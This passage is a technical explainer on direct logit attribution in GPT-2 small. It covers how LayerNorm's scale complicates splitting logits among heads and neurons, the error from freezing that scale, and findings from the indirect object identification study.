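# Direct logit attribution and the LayerNorm obstacle to decomposing the residual stream

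## How a transformer's layers add up to a prediction, and where LayerNorm intervenes

Direct logit attribution traces a language model's prediction back to the parts of the model that produced it. A language model such as GPT-2 gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue a text. The method splits a token's logit into contributions from each part of the network. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field where researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks.

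Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, adds its output to a running total. The model computes its scores from that total, which makes it possible to split the scores into contributions from each layer. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) is an obstacle to this split because the model applies it to the total before computing the scores, and normalizing a sum does not give the sum of the normalized parts.

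### One token position, from embedding to prediction

Much of the work on this problem uses GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards. Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained it as the smallest of the four models described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). It has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, processes up to 1,024 tokens at once, and represents each token position as a vector of 768 numbers.

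Suppose the text so far is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model predicts the next token at the last position, which holds "of". There, it adds a learned vector for the token "of" to a learned vector for the token's position in the text. The sum is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at a token position to which every layer adds its output.

The stream then passes through 12 blocks, each made of an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, which is how anything about "Eiffel" can reach the position of "of". It has 12 heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of vectors it computes from the streams there, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Textbooks describe this last step as stacking the heads' weighted averages and multiplying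 the stack by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one piece per head and adding the heads' separate outputs.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons, each of which computes its activation by applying a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer's output as a sum over neurons, each contributing a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. An MLP layer therefore splits into neurons much as an attention layer splits into heads. Here, "component" means anything that adds a vector to the stream, whether an embedding, a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

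After the twelfth block, the model applies a final LayerNorm and multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix that holds a direction of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of " Paris" is the dot product of the normalized stream with the direction for " Paris", plus a constant if the model has one. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

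Adding the same number to all 50,257 logits doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, as Ferrando and colleagues note. The difference between two logits is meaningful because it determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit of " Paris" exceeds that of " Rome" by 2, the model gives " Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of " Rome", whatever the two logits are. Researchers therefore often explain a logit difference, the logit of one token minus that of a chosen alternative, instead of a single logit.

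### A plain sum of terms that depend on one another

At the end of the twelfth block the residual stream at one position is

$$x_{\text{final}} = e + p + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big) + c$$

where $e$ and $p$ are the token and position embeddings, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in block $l$, $m_l$ is the output of that block's MLP layer, and $c$ collects the constant bias vectors of the attention layers. Leaving out $c$, that makes 158 vectors: two embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. None of them carries a weight, and apart from rounding the equation is exact. Someone who wants a finer split can replace the 12 MLP terms with 36,864 neurons and their biases.

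The equation is silent about where the terms came from. The model computed $m_5$, say, from the stream as it stood in the middle of the fifth block:

$$m_5 = \text{MLP}_5\big(\text{LN}(x_{\text{mid},5})\big)$$

and $x_{\text{mid},5}$ already contained the embeddings, all the heads of the first five blocks and the first four MLP layers. Change the output of a head in block 2 and $m_5$ changes with it, and so does nearly everything after.

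Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure". A short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, argues that this is of limited use to interpretability researchers. If a vector $v$ is added to the stream after some block, the stream several blocks later does not shift by $v$ or by any simple function of $v$, because the later layers receive different inputs and respond to them nonlinearly. The note also argues that being expressible as a sum does not distinguish the residual stream, since activations in a network without one can also be written as a weighted sum of all earlier layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest.

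This seems right about interventions, and it is a useful warning against reading "additive" as "linear". It is a weaker objection to using the sum to describe a single run. In the network without a residual stream, the sum has one nonzero entry and shows only that the last layer produced the output. In GPT-2 small it has 158 entries, which can differ greatly in how far each points towards " Paris". Those differences are information about the run, though they don't show what the model would have done without one of the entries.

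### LayerNorm, and what is left of it after folding

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make training faster and more stable. Applied to a residual stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries (768 in GPT-2 small), it is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

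LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean from each entry, divides by the vector's standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned bias $\beta_i$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Implementations also add a very small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. LayerNorm computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each token position in each text, over the 768 entries at that position.

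Many newer models, Llama 2 among them, use a simpler variant. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the benefit of LayerNorm came from the rescaling and that the mean subtraction was dispensable. They dropped it:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma,\qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}$$

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm across several kinds of model, with running times 7% to 64% shorter. RMSNorm and LayerNorm give the same result for a vector whose mean is zero, apart from the bias. Here, "normalization scale" means the denominator in either operation.

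Most of the LayerNorm formula is harmless to anyone who wants to split a sum. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, the same for every input: it multiplies $x$ by the matrix $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, which deletes the component of $x$ along the direction in which all entries are equal. The gain is a diagonal matrix, $\Gamma$. The bias is a constant. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ always follows, so for column vectors

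$$W\,\text{LN}(x)+b=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(W\Gamma C)\,x+(W\beta+b)$$

The matrix $W\Gamma C$ and the vector $W\beta+b$ do not depend on the input, so one can compute them once and store them in place of $W$ and $b$. The mean, gain and bias then need no separate handling. Researchers call this folding, and it leaves the model's output unchanged. TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, includes folding in its `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module. The module can also centre the weights that write to the stream, which makes the mean subtraction redundant, and centre the unembedding, which is safe because it shifts all logits equally and so leaves the softmax output unchanged.

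Folding cannot remove the division by $\sigma(x)$, which is nonlinear. Doubling the input of a linear map doubles its output, but doubling $x$ also doubles $\sigma(x)$, so the quotient stays the same. Ba and colleagues counted this invariance among LayerNorm's advantages. The division rescales every centred vector to length $\sqrt{768}$, about 27.7, without changing its direction.

Suppose the residual stream has only four numbers, and one component writes (2, −2, 0, 0) to it while another writes (0, 0, 2, −2). The total is (2, −2, 2, −2), with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. LayerNorm divides this by 2 to get (1, −1, 1, −1), and the first component's part of that is (1, −1, 0, 0). If we delete the second component, the standard deviation falls to about 1.41, and the first component's part becomes about (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). That is 41% larger, even though the first component's output hasn't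 changed.

Batch normalization, which LayerNorm replaced in these models, avoids this difficulty. It takes its statistics from many training examples and uses fixed estimates of them after training. Elhage and colleagues observe that it can then be merged entirely into the neighboring weights. LayerNorm still computes a new scale for each vector after training. Replacing that scale with a constant turns LayerNorm into an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) does this for a different purpose, replacing the variance with its expected value over inputs. The resulting formula no longer describes exactly what the original model computes.

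### Twenty-four LayerNorms inside the blocks and one at the end

Early transformers added each sublayer's output to the residual stream and then applied LayerNorm to the sum, which rescaled the stream itself after every sublayer. Radford and colleagues moved LayerNorm to the input of each attention and MLP layer and added one more after the last block. GPT-2 small therefore has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 blocks plus the final one.

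The 24 inner LayerNorms act on copies of the residual stream. Each layer normalizes a copy, computes an output from it, and adds that output to the unnormalized stream, so the sum in the equation above needs no weights. The inner LayerNorms do affect the terms of the sum, because they shape what each head and MLP layer receives and hence what it writes. But once a run is over and its 158 vectors are recorded, we can add them up without knowing what any inner LayerNorm did.

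The final LayerNorm is the only one between the summed stream and the logits. With its mean, gain and bias folded into the unembedding, the logit of a token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{w_t\cdot x_{\text{final}}}{\sigma(x_{\text{final}})}+b_t$$

where $w_t$ is the folded unembedding direction of $t$ and $b_t$ a constant. The numerator splits over the components without remainder. The denominator is a single number, shared by all the logits at that position, and every component had a hand in it. Direct logit attribution takes the number from the recorded run and treats it as a constant, a frozen scale.

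Researchers who also want to follow influence through the inner layers meet the same difficulty at every step. Elhage and colleagues treat each scale as a variable weight on all the paths that run through that LayerNorm, but they concede that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. Heimersheim (2024) raises a different concern in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, that nobody knew whether LayerNorm is important to a trained model's computation. If it is, freezing its scale could hide part of what a researcher is looking for. The abstract of *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, which extends his removal of LayerNorm to larger models, also describes LayerNorm's role in a trained model as poorly understood.

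### Measuring a model and intervening in it

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Heimersheim measured a loss of 3.095 for the original GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. This corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 4.5% for the correct token.

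Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and then runs the rest of the model. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input. Zero is the crudest choice because it can push later layers into states that never occur on ordinary text.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying one MLP layer's output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

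In both kinds of experiment, the layers after the altered component recompute their outputs, and the final normalization scale changes too. In the recorded sum, all of these stay fixed. Removing a component with a large term in the sum could therefore have little effect, while removing one with a small term could have a large effect because later layers depend on it. Since the terms depend on one another and share a denominator that depends on them all, it is unclear in what sense one logit can be divided among the components.

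## The algebra of direct logit attribution and of its error

For a single recorded run, direct logit attribution divides a logit exactly among the model's components. A component's share differs from the amount by which the logit would fall without that component, because removing it also changes the LayerNorm scale that divides the remaining terms.

### From the logit lens to single components

Direct logit attribution (DLA) grew out of a simpler technique, the logit lens, introduced in nostalgebraist's LessWrong post *interpreting GPT* (2020). The post mainly uses the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 blocks and represents each position with 1,600 numbers. It applies the output matrix to the residual stream after each block, as if the model ended there. Many of the intermediate states gave sensible guesses for the next token. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", one of the earlier readings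 ranked "oreceptor" first, and later readings moved to "oregressive", which is how the text continues.

A lens reading covers everything the model has written to the stream so far, so it can show that the best guess changed between two blocks, but not which head changed it. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that looked at the attention and MLP parts of each block separately. Later that year Elhage and colleagues argued that the stream isn't the fundamental object to study, because it is only the sum of what many heads and neurons wrote. They worked out how each part of the sum connects to the logits. For a head $h$ and a token $t$ they computed a "logit effect"

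$$(W_U\,W_O^h\,z^h)_t$$

where $z^h$ is the head's attention-weighted average, $W_O^h$ its output matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding. They used this to show which tokens an induction head promotes in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. (An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the present token and copies whatever came after it.) Their models were toys with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, and they set LayerNorm aside. DLA extends the same calculation to every component of a full model and puts the normalization scale back in.

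### An exact split of one logit

Write $c_i$ for the centred output of component $i$, meaning its output vector with that vector's own mean subtracted from every entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the centred outputs add up to the centred final residual stream, $r=\sum_i c_i$. Let $s$ be the final normalization scale, and let $w$ be the token's unembedding direction with the gain folded in. Then

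$$\text{logit}=\frac{r\cdot w}{s}+k=\sum_i\frac{c_i\cdot w}{s}+k,\qquad \text{DLA}(c_i)=\frac{c_i\cdot w}{s}$$

The constant $k$ collects the biases. It depends on the token but not on the text, and it is not attributed to any component.

This is exact for the run that occurred, because the model really did divide by the recorded $s$.

All the terms at one position are divided by the same scale $s$, so $s$ doesn't affect their ranking or ratios. It does affect the size of each contribution in logits, and so the average of a head's contributions over many texts. If $s$ is 100 at one position and 50 at another, the same vector contributes twice as much to the logit at the second.

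Some terms have a simple interpretation. The token embedding's term depends only on the current token, apart from the scale. Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct path from embedding to unembedding can only supply bigram statistics (how often one token follows another), such as "Obama" following "Barack". A neuron's term is its activation, divided by $s$, times a number that depends only on the weights. Whenever its activation is positive, the neuron therefore favours and disfavours the same tokens in the same proportions, and only the strength varies with the text.

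### Logit differences and centred logits

Since softmax ignores anything that raises all logits equally, a component can have a large DLA for " Paris" and no influence on the prediction. It may have raised " Rome", " the" and every other token by just as much. A logit difference removes this common part. Because DLA is linear in $w$, we can subtract the two token directions first and take one dot product:

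$$\text{DLA}_{X-Y}(c_i)=\frac{c_i\cdot(w_X-w_Y)}{s}$$

The result depends on the rival token. If the rival is " Rome", a head that promotes European capitals in general may score near zero, and the credit goes to the components that favor " Paris" over " Rome". If the rival is " banana", the same head may get the highest score. Both results are correct, since each measures contributions to a different logit difference.

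Centring the logits avoids the choice. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, subtract the average of all logits at a position from each of them, which removes any shift common to the whole vocabulary. This replaces $w$ in the formula with $w$ minus the average token direction. A centred logit is also the average of the token's logit differences with every token in the vocabulary. Most of the 50,257 tokens are implausible continuations of any given text, so a centred logit is a poor measure of how the two or three plausible ones compare.

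DLA decomposes logits, not probabilities. A token's log probability is its logit minus the log of the sum of exponentiated logits over the whole vocabulary, and the second term isn't a sum of contributions from individual components. For example, a component can leave the logits of " Paris" and " Rome" unchanged and still make both tokens less probable by raising the logit of " Lyon".

### Tracing a head's contribution to source positions

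Because a head's output is a weighted sum over source positions, its DLA splits further without any new approximation. If the head at position $i$ gives attention weight $A_{ij}$ to position $j$ and reads the value vector $v_j$ there, the part of its DLA that came from position $j$ is

$$\frac{A_{ij}\,(W_O v_j)\cdot w}{s}$$

with $W_Ov_j$ centred like any other output. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, this can show how much of a head's push towards " Paris" it picked up at the tokens of "Eiffel" and how much at "city". The attention weights alone can mislead. As Elhage and colleagues observed, heads sometimes rest on a default token when they find nothing relevant, and the value vector there tends to be small. A head may thus give most of its attention to the first token of a text and take almost nothing from it.

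The value vector is a linear function of the normalized residual stream at position $j$, so one can split the head's contribution again among the earlier components that wrote to the stream there. This split treats the recorded attention weights and the recorded scale of the inner LayerNorm at position $j$ as constants, although the model computed both from its input. Each further step backwards adds another such quantity. The procedure stops at an MLP layer, because the nonlinear activation function doesn't pass a sum through term by term. Ordinary DLA avoids these further assumptions by crediting each contribution to the last component that wrote it to the stream.

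### The calculation in TransformerLens

Most published code for DLA follows the same pattern, and the listing in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) shows it in full. The user runs the model once while the library stores every activation, including the scale that each LayerNorm computed at each position. The user picks a level of detail, such as whole layers, heads or neurons, and the library stacks the corresponding output vectors. It subtracts each vector's mean, divides by the stored scale of the final LayerNorm, and takes the dot product with the correct token's direction. If the user also supplies an incorrect token, the library subtracts that token's direction from the correct token's before taking the dot product.

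The documentation explains that the code doesn't apply LayerNorm to each component separately because the scale belongs to the whole residual stream at a position. A fresh LayerNorm would rescale every component to the same length, so a head that wrote almost nothing would count as much as one that dominated the stream, and the normalized components would no longer sum to the normalized stream. For the logit lens, TransformerLens does recompute the mean and scale from each intermediate state, which is consistent because the lens treats each state as a complete stream.

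The function that prepares the components divides by the scale but doesn't multiply by the gain, so its results match the formula above only if the user loaded the model with the gain already folded into the unembedding.

The other detail is that the documentation's DLA example mishandles positions. It uses a tiny model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the", and looks for the attention layer that contributes most to " road". The code finds the largest of all 70 values (ten components at seven positions), then treats its index in the flattened list as a component number. The index is 5, counting from zero, so the code prints the name of the fourth attention layer. But that entry is the token embedding at the sixth position. A contribution to a next token is meaningful only at the position where the model predicts that token, which for " road" is the seventh.

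### Direct, indirect and total effect

If a head contributed 0.8 to the logit of " Paris", a researcher usually also wants to know what would have happened without the head. That question has several versions, which differ in how much of the model is allowed to respond to its removal.

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, gives a compact way to see the split. If a head writes $a$ and $R(a)$ stands for what the later layers add, then, leaving out LayerNorm and the rest of the stream,

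$$\text{logits}=W_U\,a+W_U\,R(a)$$

Wendler labels the two terms the direct and the indirect effect. The second label can mislead, because $R(a)$ also includes what later layers would have written if the head had written nothing. The head's influence through later layers is $R(a) - R(0)$.

DLA can be zero for a head that the prediction depends on. An induction head, for example, can find the place to copy from only if a head in an earlier layer has written to each position which token came before it. That earlier head may write nothing in the direction of the predicted token. Its DLA is then zero, and DLA attributes the pair's whole effect to the induction head.

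The total effect is the change in a logit when someone alters a component and lets every later layer respond. It includes both routes, and the final scale changes along with everything else. The direct effect leaves the later layers alone. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define it by subtracting the component's output from the residual stream after the last block, applying the final LayerNorm and the unembedding again, and comparing the logits:

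$$\text{DE}(c)=\frac{r\cdot w}{s}-\frac{(r-c)\cdot w}{s'}$$

Here $s'$ is the scale of the reduced stream $r-c$. The constant $k$ cancels.

Papers differ in what they call the "direct effect". Rushing and Nanda use the term for DLA, which keeps the original scale. In this report, as in Baroni and colleagues, the direct effect always includes the new scale.

If no later attention or MLP layer reads a component's output, its total effect equals its direct effect. In GPT-2 this holds for the last MLP layer and its neurons, but not for the heads of the last block, because the last MLP layer reads their output. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers of a block read the same stream in parallel, so it also holds for the heads of the last block. Rushing and Nanda used this. If ablating such a head changes a logit by an amount that differs from its DLA, only the final LayerNorm scale can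 explain the difference.

For earlier components, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect if we define the indirect effect as the remainder. But if we measure the indirect effect separately, by keeping the component's own output in the final stream and changing only what later layers wrote in response, the two effects need not add up to the total. This is because both pass through the same LayerNorm division, and the size of each depends on whether the other has already changed the scale.

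### The error from freezing the scale

The gap between the direct effect and DLA follows from the two definitions in one step:

$$\text{DE}(c)-\text{DLA}(c)=\frac{r\cdot w}{s}-\frac{(r-c)\cdot w}{s'}-\frac{c\cdot w}{s}=\big((r-c)\cdot w\big)\left(\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

The component's own contribution to the logit, $c\cdot w$, has dropped out. The remaining term is the score that everything else gave the token, multiplied by the change in the reciprocal of the scale. Removing a component removes its own contribution, which DLA counts correctly, but also rescales every other component's contribution, which DLA ignores. A component that wrote nothing in the token's direction can still change the logit substantially if its vector was long enough to affect the scale.

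Rushing and Nanda derived an equivalent formula for the general case in which another output $c'$ takes the place of $c$. With $L=r\cdot w/s$ for the logit without its constant, the change in the logit is

$$\left(\frac{s}{s'}-1\right)L+\frac{s}{s'}\cdot\frac{(c'-c)\cdot w}{s}$$

where $s'$ is now the scale after the replacement. Setting $c'$ to zero and reversing the sign gives back the direct effect. This version also makes it easy to see how a small change in scale can matter. Suppose $L$ is 15, a head's DLA is 0.5, and removing the head makes the scale slightly smaller, so that $s/s'=1.02$. The other components together account for 14.5, and they grow by 2%, or 0.29. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 and not by 0.5. The approximation that the scale is constant was off by only 2%, but the estimate of the head's effect was more than double the true value.

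The error is zero in two cases. One is that the other components together are neutral about the token, $(r-c)\cdot w=0$, so there is nothing to stretch. The other is that the scale stays the same. Since

$$s'^2=s^2-\frac{2\,c\cdot r-\lVert c\rVert^2}{d}$$

the scale stays the same only if $2\,c\cdot r=\lVert c\rVert^2$. Being at right angles to the rest of the stream isn't enough. Such a component still adds to the length of the whole, so removing it shrinks the scale. To leave the scale unchanged, a component has to point slightly against the rest.

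Rushing and Nanda expect that removing a component will usually shrink the scale, because components often write in similar directions. They expect this especially when a head strongly promotes the right token, since other components are probably promoting it too. The other components' score is then positive and $1/s-1/s'$ is negative, so the error is negative, and DLA makes a helpful component look more necessary than it is. Removing a component that points strongly against the stream increases the scale, and the error changes sign.

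The formula also shows that the size of the error depends on whether we use raw logits, centred logits or logit differences. Suppose the other components contribute 50 to every logit. This offset doesn't change the output probabilities, but with $s/s'=1.02$ it adds $-1$ to the error for every token. Centring the logits or taking a logit difference removes this part of the error. The error in a logit difference depends only on how much more the other components contribute to one logit than to the other. If that gap is 3, the same 2% change in scale produces an error of size 0.06.

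The size of the error in practice depends on the lengths and directions of actual outputs, so the algebra alone can't determine it. In GPT-2 small, the error averaged about half the size of the direct effect for the heads that Baroni and colleagues measured.

### A worked example

Four coordinates and two components are enough to see the quantities come apart. Let the gain be 1 and all biases zero, and let the two components write

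$$a=(3,-3,3,-3),\qquad b=(4,4,-4,-4)$$

Both have mean zero. Their sum is $r=(7,1,-1,-7)$, and the average of its squared entries is $(49+1+1+49)/4=25$, so $s=5$. The logit of token X is the first coordinate of $r/s$, which is $7/5=1.4$, and the logit of token Y is the second, which is $1/5=0.2$.

The DLA for X is $3/5=0.6$ for $a$ and $4/5=0.8$ for $b$, which add up to 1.4. Removing $b$ leaves only $a$, with a scale of 3, so the logit of X becomes $3/3=1$. Removing $a$ instead leaves $b$, with a scale of 4 and a logit of $4/4=1$. Each removal lowers the logit by 0.4, so the two direct effects are equal, even though $b$ has a higher DLA than $a$. The direct effects add up to 0.8, well short of 1.4.

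Component $b$ wrote the same number, 4, in both coordinates, so its DLA for the logit difference, X minus Y, is zero. But removing $b$ raises the difference from 1.2 to 2.0, since $a$ alone gives X a logit of 1 and Y a logit of $-1$. In this run, $b$ reduced the difference entirely through its effect on the scale. Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, known as entropy neurons, work mainly in this way.

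For component $a$, by contrast, DLA predicts the effect of removal exactly. Its DLA is 1.2, and removing it lowers the logit difference from 1.2 to 0. The scale changes from 5 to 4, but this does not affect the difference because $b$, which remains, contributes equally to the logits of X and Y.

| Quantity | Component | DLA | Direct effect | Gradient times component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of X | a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.096 |
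| Logit of X | b | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.096 |
| Logit of X minus logit of Y | a | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.768 |
| Logit of X minus logit of Y | b | 0 | −0.8 | −0.768 |

The logit lens divides the same total in another way. If the model writes $a$ first, the lens reading for X is 1.0 after $a$ and 1.4 after $b$. The increase of 0.4 is $b$'s direct effect, because the earlier reading is what remains after removing $b$ and recomputing the scale. The increases always add up to the final logit, but each one depends on the order in which the model writes the vectors. If the model wrote $b$ first, $b$ would get 1.0 and $a$ would get 0.4.

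It seems hard to call any one of these the correct contribution. DLA contributions sum to the logit and don't depend on the order in which components are considered, but they fail to predict what removing a component does. The direct effect predicts this, but direct effects don't sum to the logit. There is reason to prefer DLA for describing how the model assembled a logit, but a claim that a head matters for a prediction requires at least the direct effect, and probably the total effect as well.

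### Why gradient contributions sum to zero

The last column of the table comes from a common way of measuring importance in neural networks. It takes the gradient of the output with respect to an input, which says how fast the output changes as the input changes, and multiplies it by the input. For a plain linear map this gives the same answer as DLA. For LayerNorm it gives

$$\frac{c_i\cdot w}{s}-\frac{c_i\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,L$$

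The first term is the component's DLA. The second is the logit multiplied by the component's share of the stream's squared length. In the example, $a$ has a share of 36/100 and $b$ has a share of 64/100, so the results for X are $0.6-0.36\times1.4=0.096$ for $a$ and $0.8-0.64\times1.4=-0.096$ for $b$.

The two cancel for any number of components, any vectors and any token. The DLA terms add up to $L$ and the shares add up to 1, so the total is $L-L=0$. This happens because LayerNorm is invariant to rescaling. If we increase every component by 1%, the scale also grows by 1% and the logit does not change. The sum of the gradient terms is the rate at which the logit changes under this uniform increase, so it must be zero.

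Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove the general statement for any differentiable loss and any final normalization that ignores the scale of its input. They were interested in training, where it means a model can't lower its loss just by making its final vector longer. The proof leaves out the small constant that implementations add under the square root. With this constant, the gradient terms add up to a tiny fraction of the logit instead of exactly zero.

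The negative value for $b$ isn't a mistake, although removing $b$ lowers the logit of X. Multiply $b$ by a factor $t$ and the logit becomes

$$\frac{3+4t}{\sqrt{9+16t^2}}$$

This is 1 at $t=0$, rises to about 1.414 at $t=0.75$, then falls slightly to 1.4 at $t=1$. In the actual run, $b$ was slightly past the point where increasing it helps. The gradient there correctly gives the effect of a small change in $b$, but it is almost no guide to the effect of removing $b$ entirely.

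Researchers sometimes say that DLA uses a linear approximation of LayerNorm, but that phrase can refer to two different maps. Wendler, for instance, leaves LayerNorm out on the ground that its first-order approximation is accurate. A first-order approximation usually means the tangent at $r$, whose slope is the gradient. The tangent puts the whole logit into its constant term and leaves nothing to divide among the components. DLA instead divides by the recorded $s$. This map has the wrong slope at $r$ because it treats the scale as fixed, but it gives the right logit at $r$ and has no constant apart from $k$, so the components' terms and $k$ add up to the logit.

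The same consideration explains a choice in layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass an output score back through a network. At each layer they divide the score among that layer's inputs and try to keep the total unchanged. If they used gradient times input at a LayerNorm, the shares would add up to zero, and the whole score would disappear at the first normalization they reached. Ali and colleagues (2022) and Achtibat and colleagues (2024), who adapted the approach to transformers, hold LayerNorm's denominator constant, which makes the operation linear and preserves the total. At the final LayerNorm this gives the same division as DLA, and like DLA it ignores any effect a component has on the scale.

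Shares that add up to the total don't necessarily measure causal effects, though. In the example, the scores of 1.2 and 0 for X minus Y add up exactly, yet removing the component with a score of 0 changes the difference by 0.8.

### RMSNorm, extra normalization and capped logits

The formulas so far assume GPT-2's design. RMSNorm requires the smallest adjustment. It does not subtract the mean, so the components enter the sum uncentred, and TransformerLens skips the centring step for models that use it. The error formula is the same except that its vectors are uncentred, and Rushing and Nanda note that the mechanism they describe applies to RMSNorm in the same way. The worked example does not change either, because its vectors have mean zero.

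LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ in how they treat a component that writes the same number to every coordinate. If we add a third component $(1,1,1,1)$ to the example, LayerNorm removes it. RMSNorm keeps it, so the stream becomes $(8,2,0,-6)$, with a scale of about 5.10. The new component has a DLA of about 0.20 for both X and Y, so it contributes nothing to their difference, but the larger scale shrinks that difference from 1.2 to about 1.18.

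Some newer designs, such as Peri-LN, which Kanavalau and colleagues mention, normalize each sublayer's output as well as its input. Each layer then adds its normalized output to the residual stream, so attribution to whole layers works as before. The outputs still add up, and the final scale is still the only one between their sum and the logits. Splitting an attention layer into heads requires a second frozen scale, because the heads' outputs add up before the extra normalization. Each head's contribution is therefore divided by two frozen scales, that of the extra normalization and the final one.

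Removing a head changes both scales. If $a$ and $b$ were the only two heads of such a layer, the layer would add $(a+b)/5$ to the stream, and without $b$ it would add $a/3$. The contribution from $a$ would therefore grow by two thirds before the final LayerNorm is applied. Apart from the gain, the layer's output always has the same length, so removing one head rescales the contributions of the others to keep that length. A researcher who reports a direct effect for such a model has to say whether it includes the change in this extra scale.

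Capped logits cause a different problem, because the nonlinearity comes after the unembedding. Some models pass each logit $z$ through a function such as $\kappa\tanh(z/\kappa)$, which keeps it between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. DLA still splits $z$ exactly, but the model computes its probabilities from the capped value. With $\kappa=30$, logits of 18 and 15 become about 16.1 and 13.9, so a difference of 3 shrinks to about 2.2. For logits of 24 and 21, the same difference shrinks to about 1.8.

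This undermines the argument for centring, because a uniform increase before the cap now compresses the differences between high logits and makes the model less certain. The cap is an increasing function, so it preserves the order of the tokens, and DLA can still show which parts of the sum put one token ahead of another. To translate the parts into capped logits, one could freeze the ratio of capped to uncapped value for each token, just as DLA freezes the scale. But the ratio differs between tokens, so a component that raises X and Y equally before the cap would no longer get a score of zero for their difference.

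## What studies of single behaviours found with direct logit attribution

Researchers have mostly applied DLA to narrow tasks where they know the right next token. They look for components with large scores, then ablate or patch those components to see whether the prediction depends on them. The two methods often agree about which components write the answer, but agree much less about how much the prediction depends on each one.

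### The heads that choose between two names

The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is " Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so they called the task indirect object identification. They built the prompts by filling 15 templates with random single-token names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, a probability ratio of about 35. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts, and its average probability was 49%.

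The logit difference compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is only 79.7%, possibly because the correct name must have a higher logit than every other token to count as a success.

To find the heads behind the difference, Wang and colleagues introduced a technique called path patching. They replaced one head's output at the last position with its output on a matching prompt that contained three unrelated names, and held all other heads at their original outputs. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 favoured the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the wrong one. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is in the tenth of the 12 blocks.)

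Path patching resembles DLA, but it recomputes the outputs of the MLP layers and the final LayerNorm, so the "direct effect" in Wang and colleagues' paper includes influence that passes through MLP layers.

They came closer to DLA when they took the dot product of each head's output with the two names' unembedding directions. For the three helpful heads, which they called name movers, the correlation between attention to a name and output in that name's direction was above 0.81 over 500 prompts. The dot products leave out the normalization scale, as they acknowledge in a footnote, but the approximations they tried gave similar plots. The scale probably varies little between prompts because the prompts are so alike.

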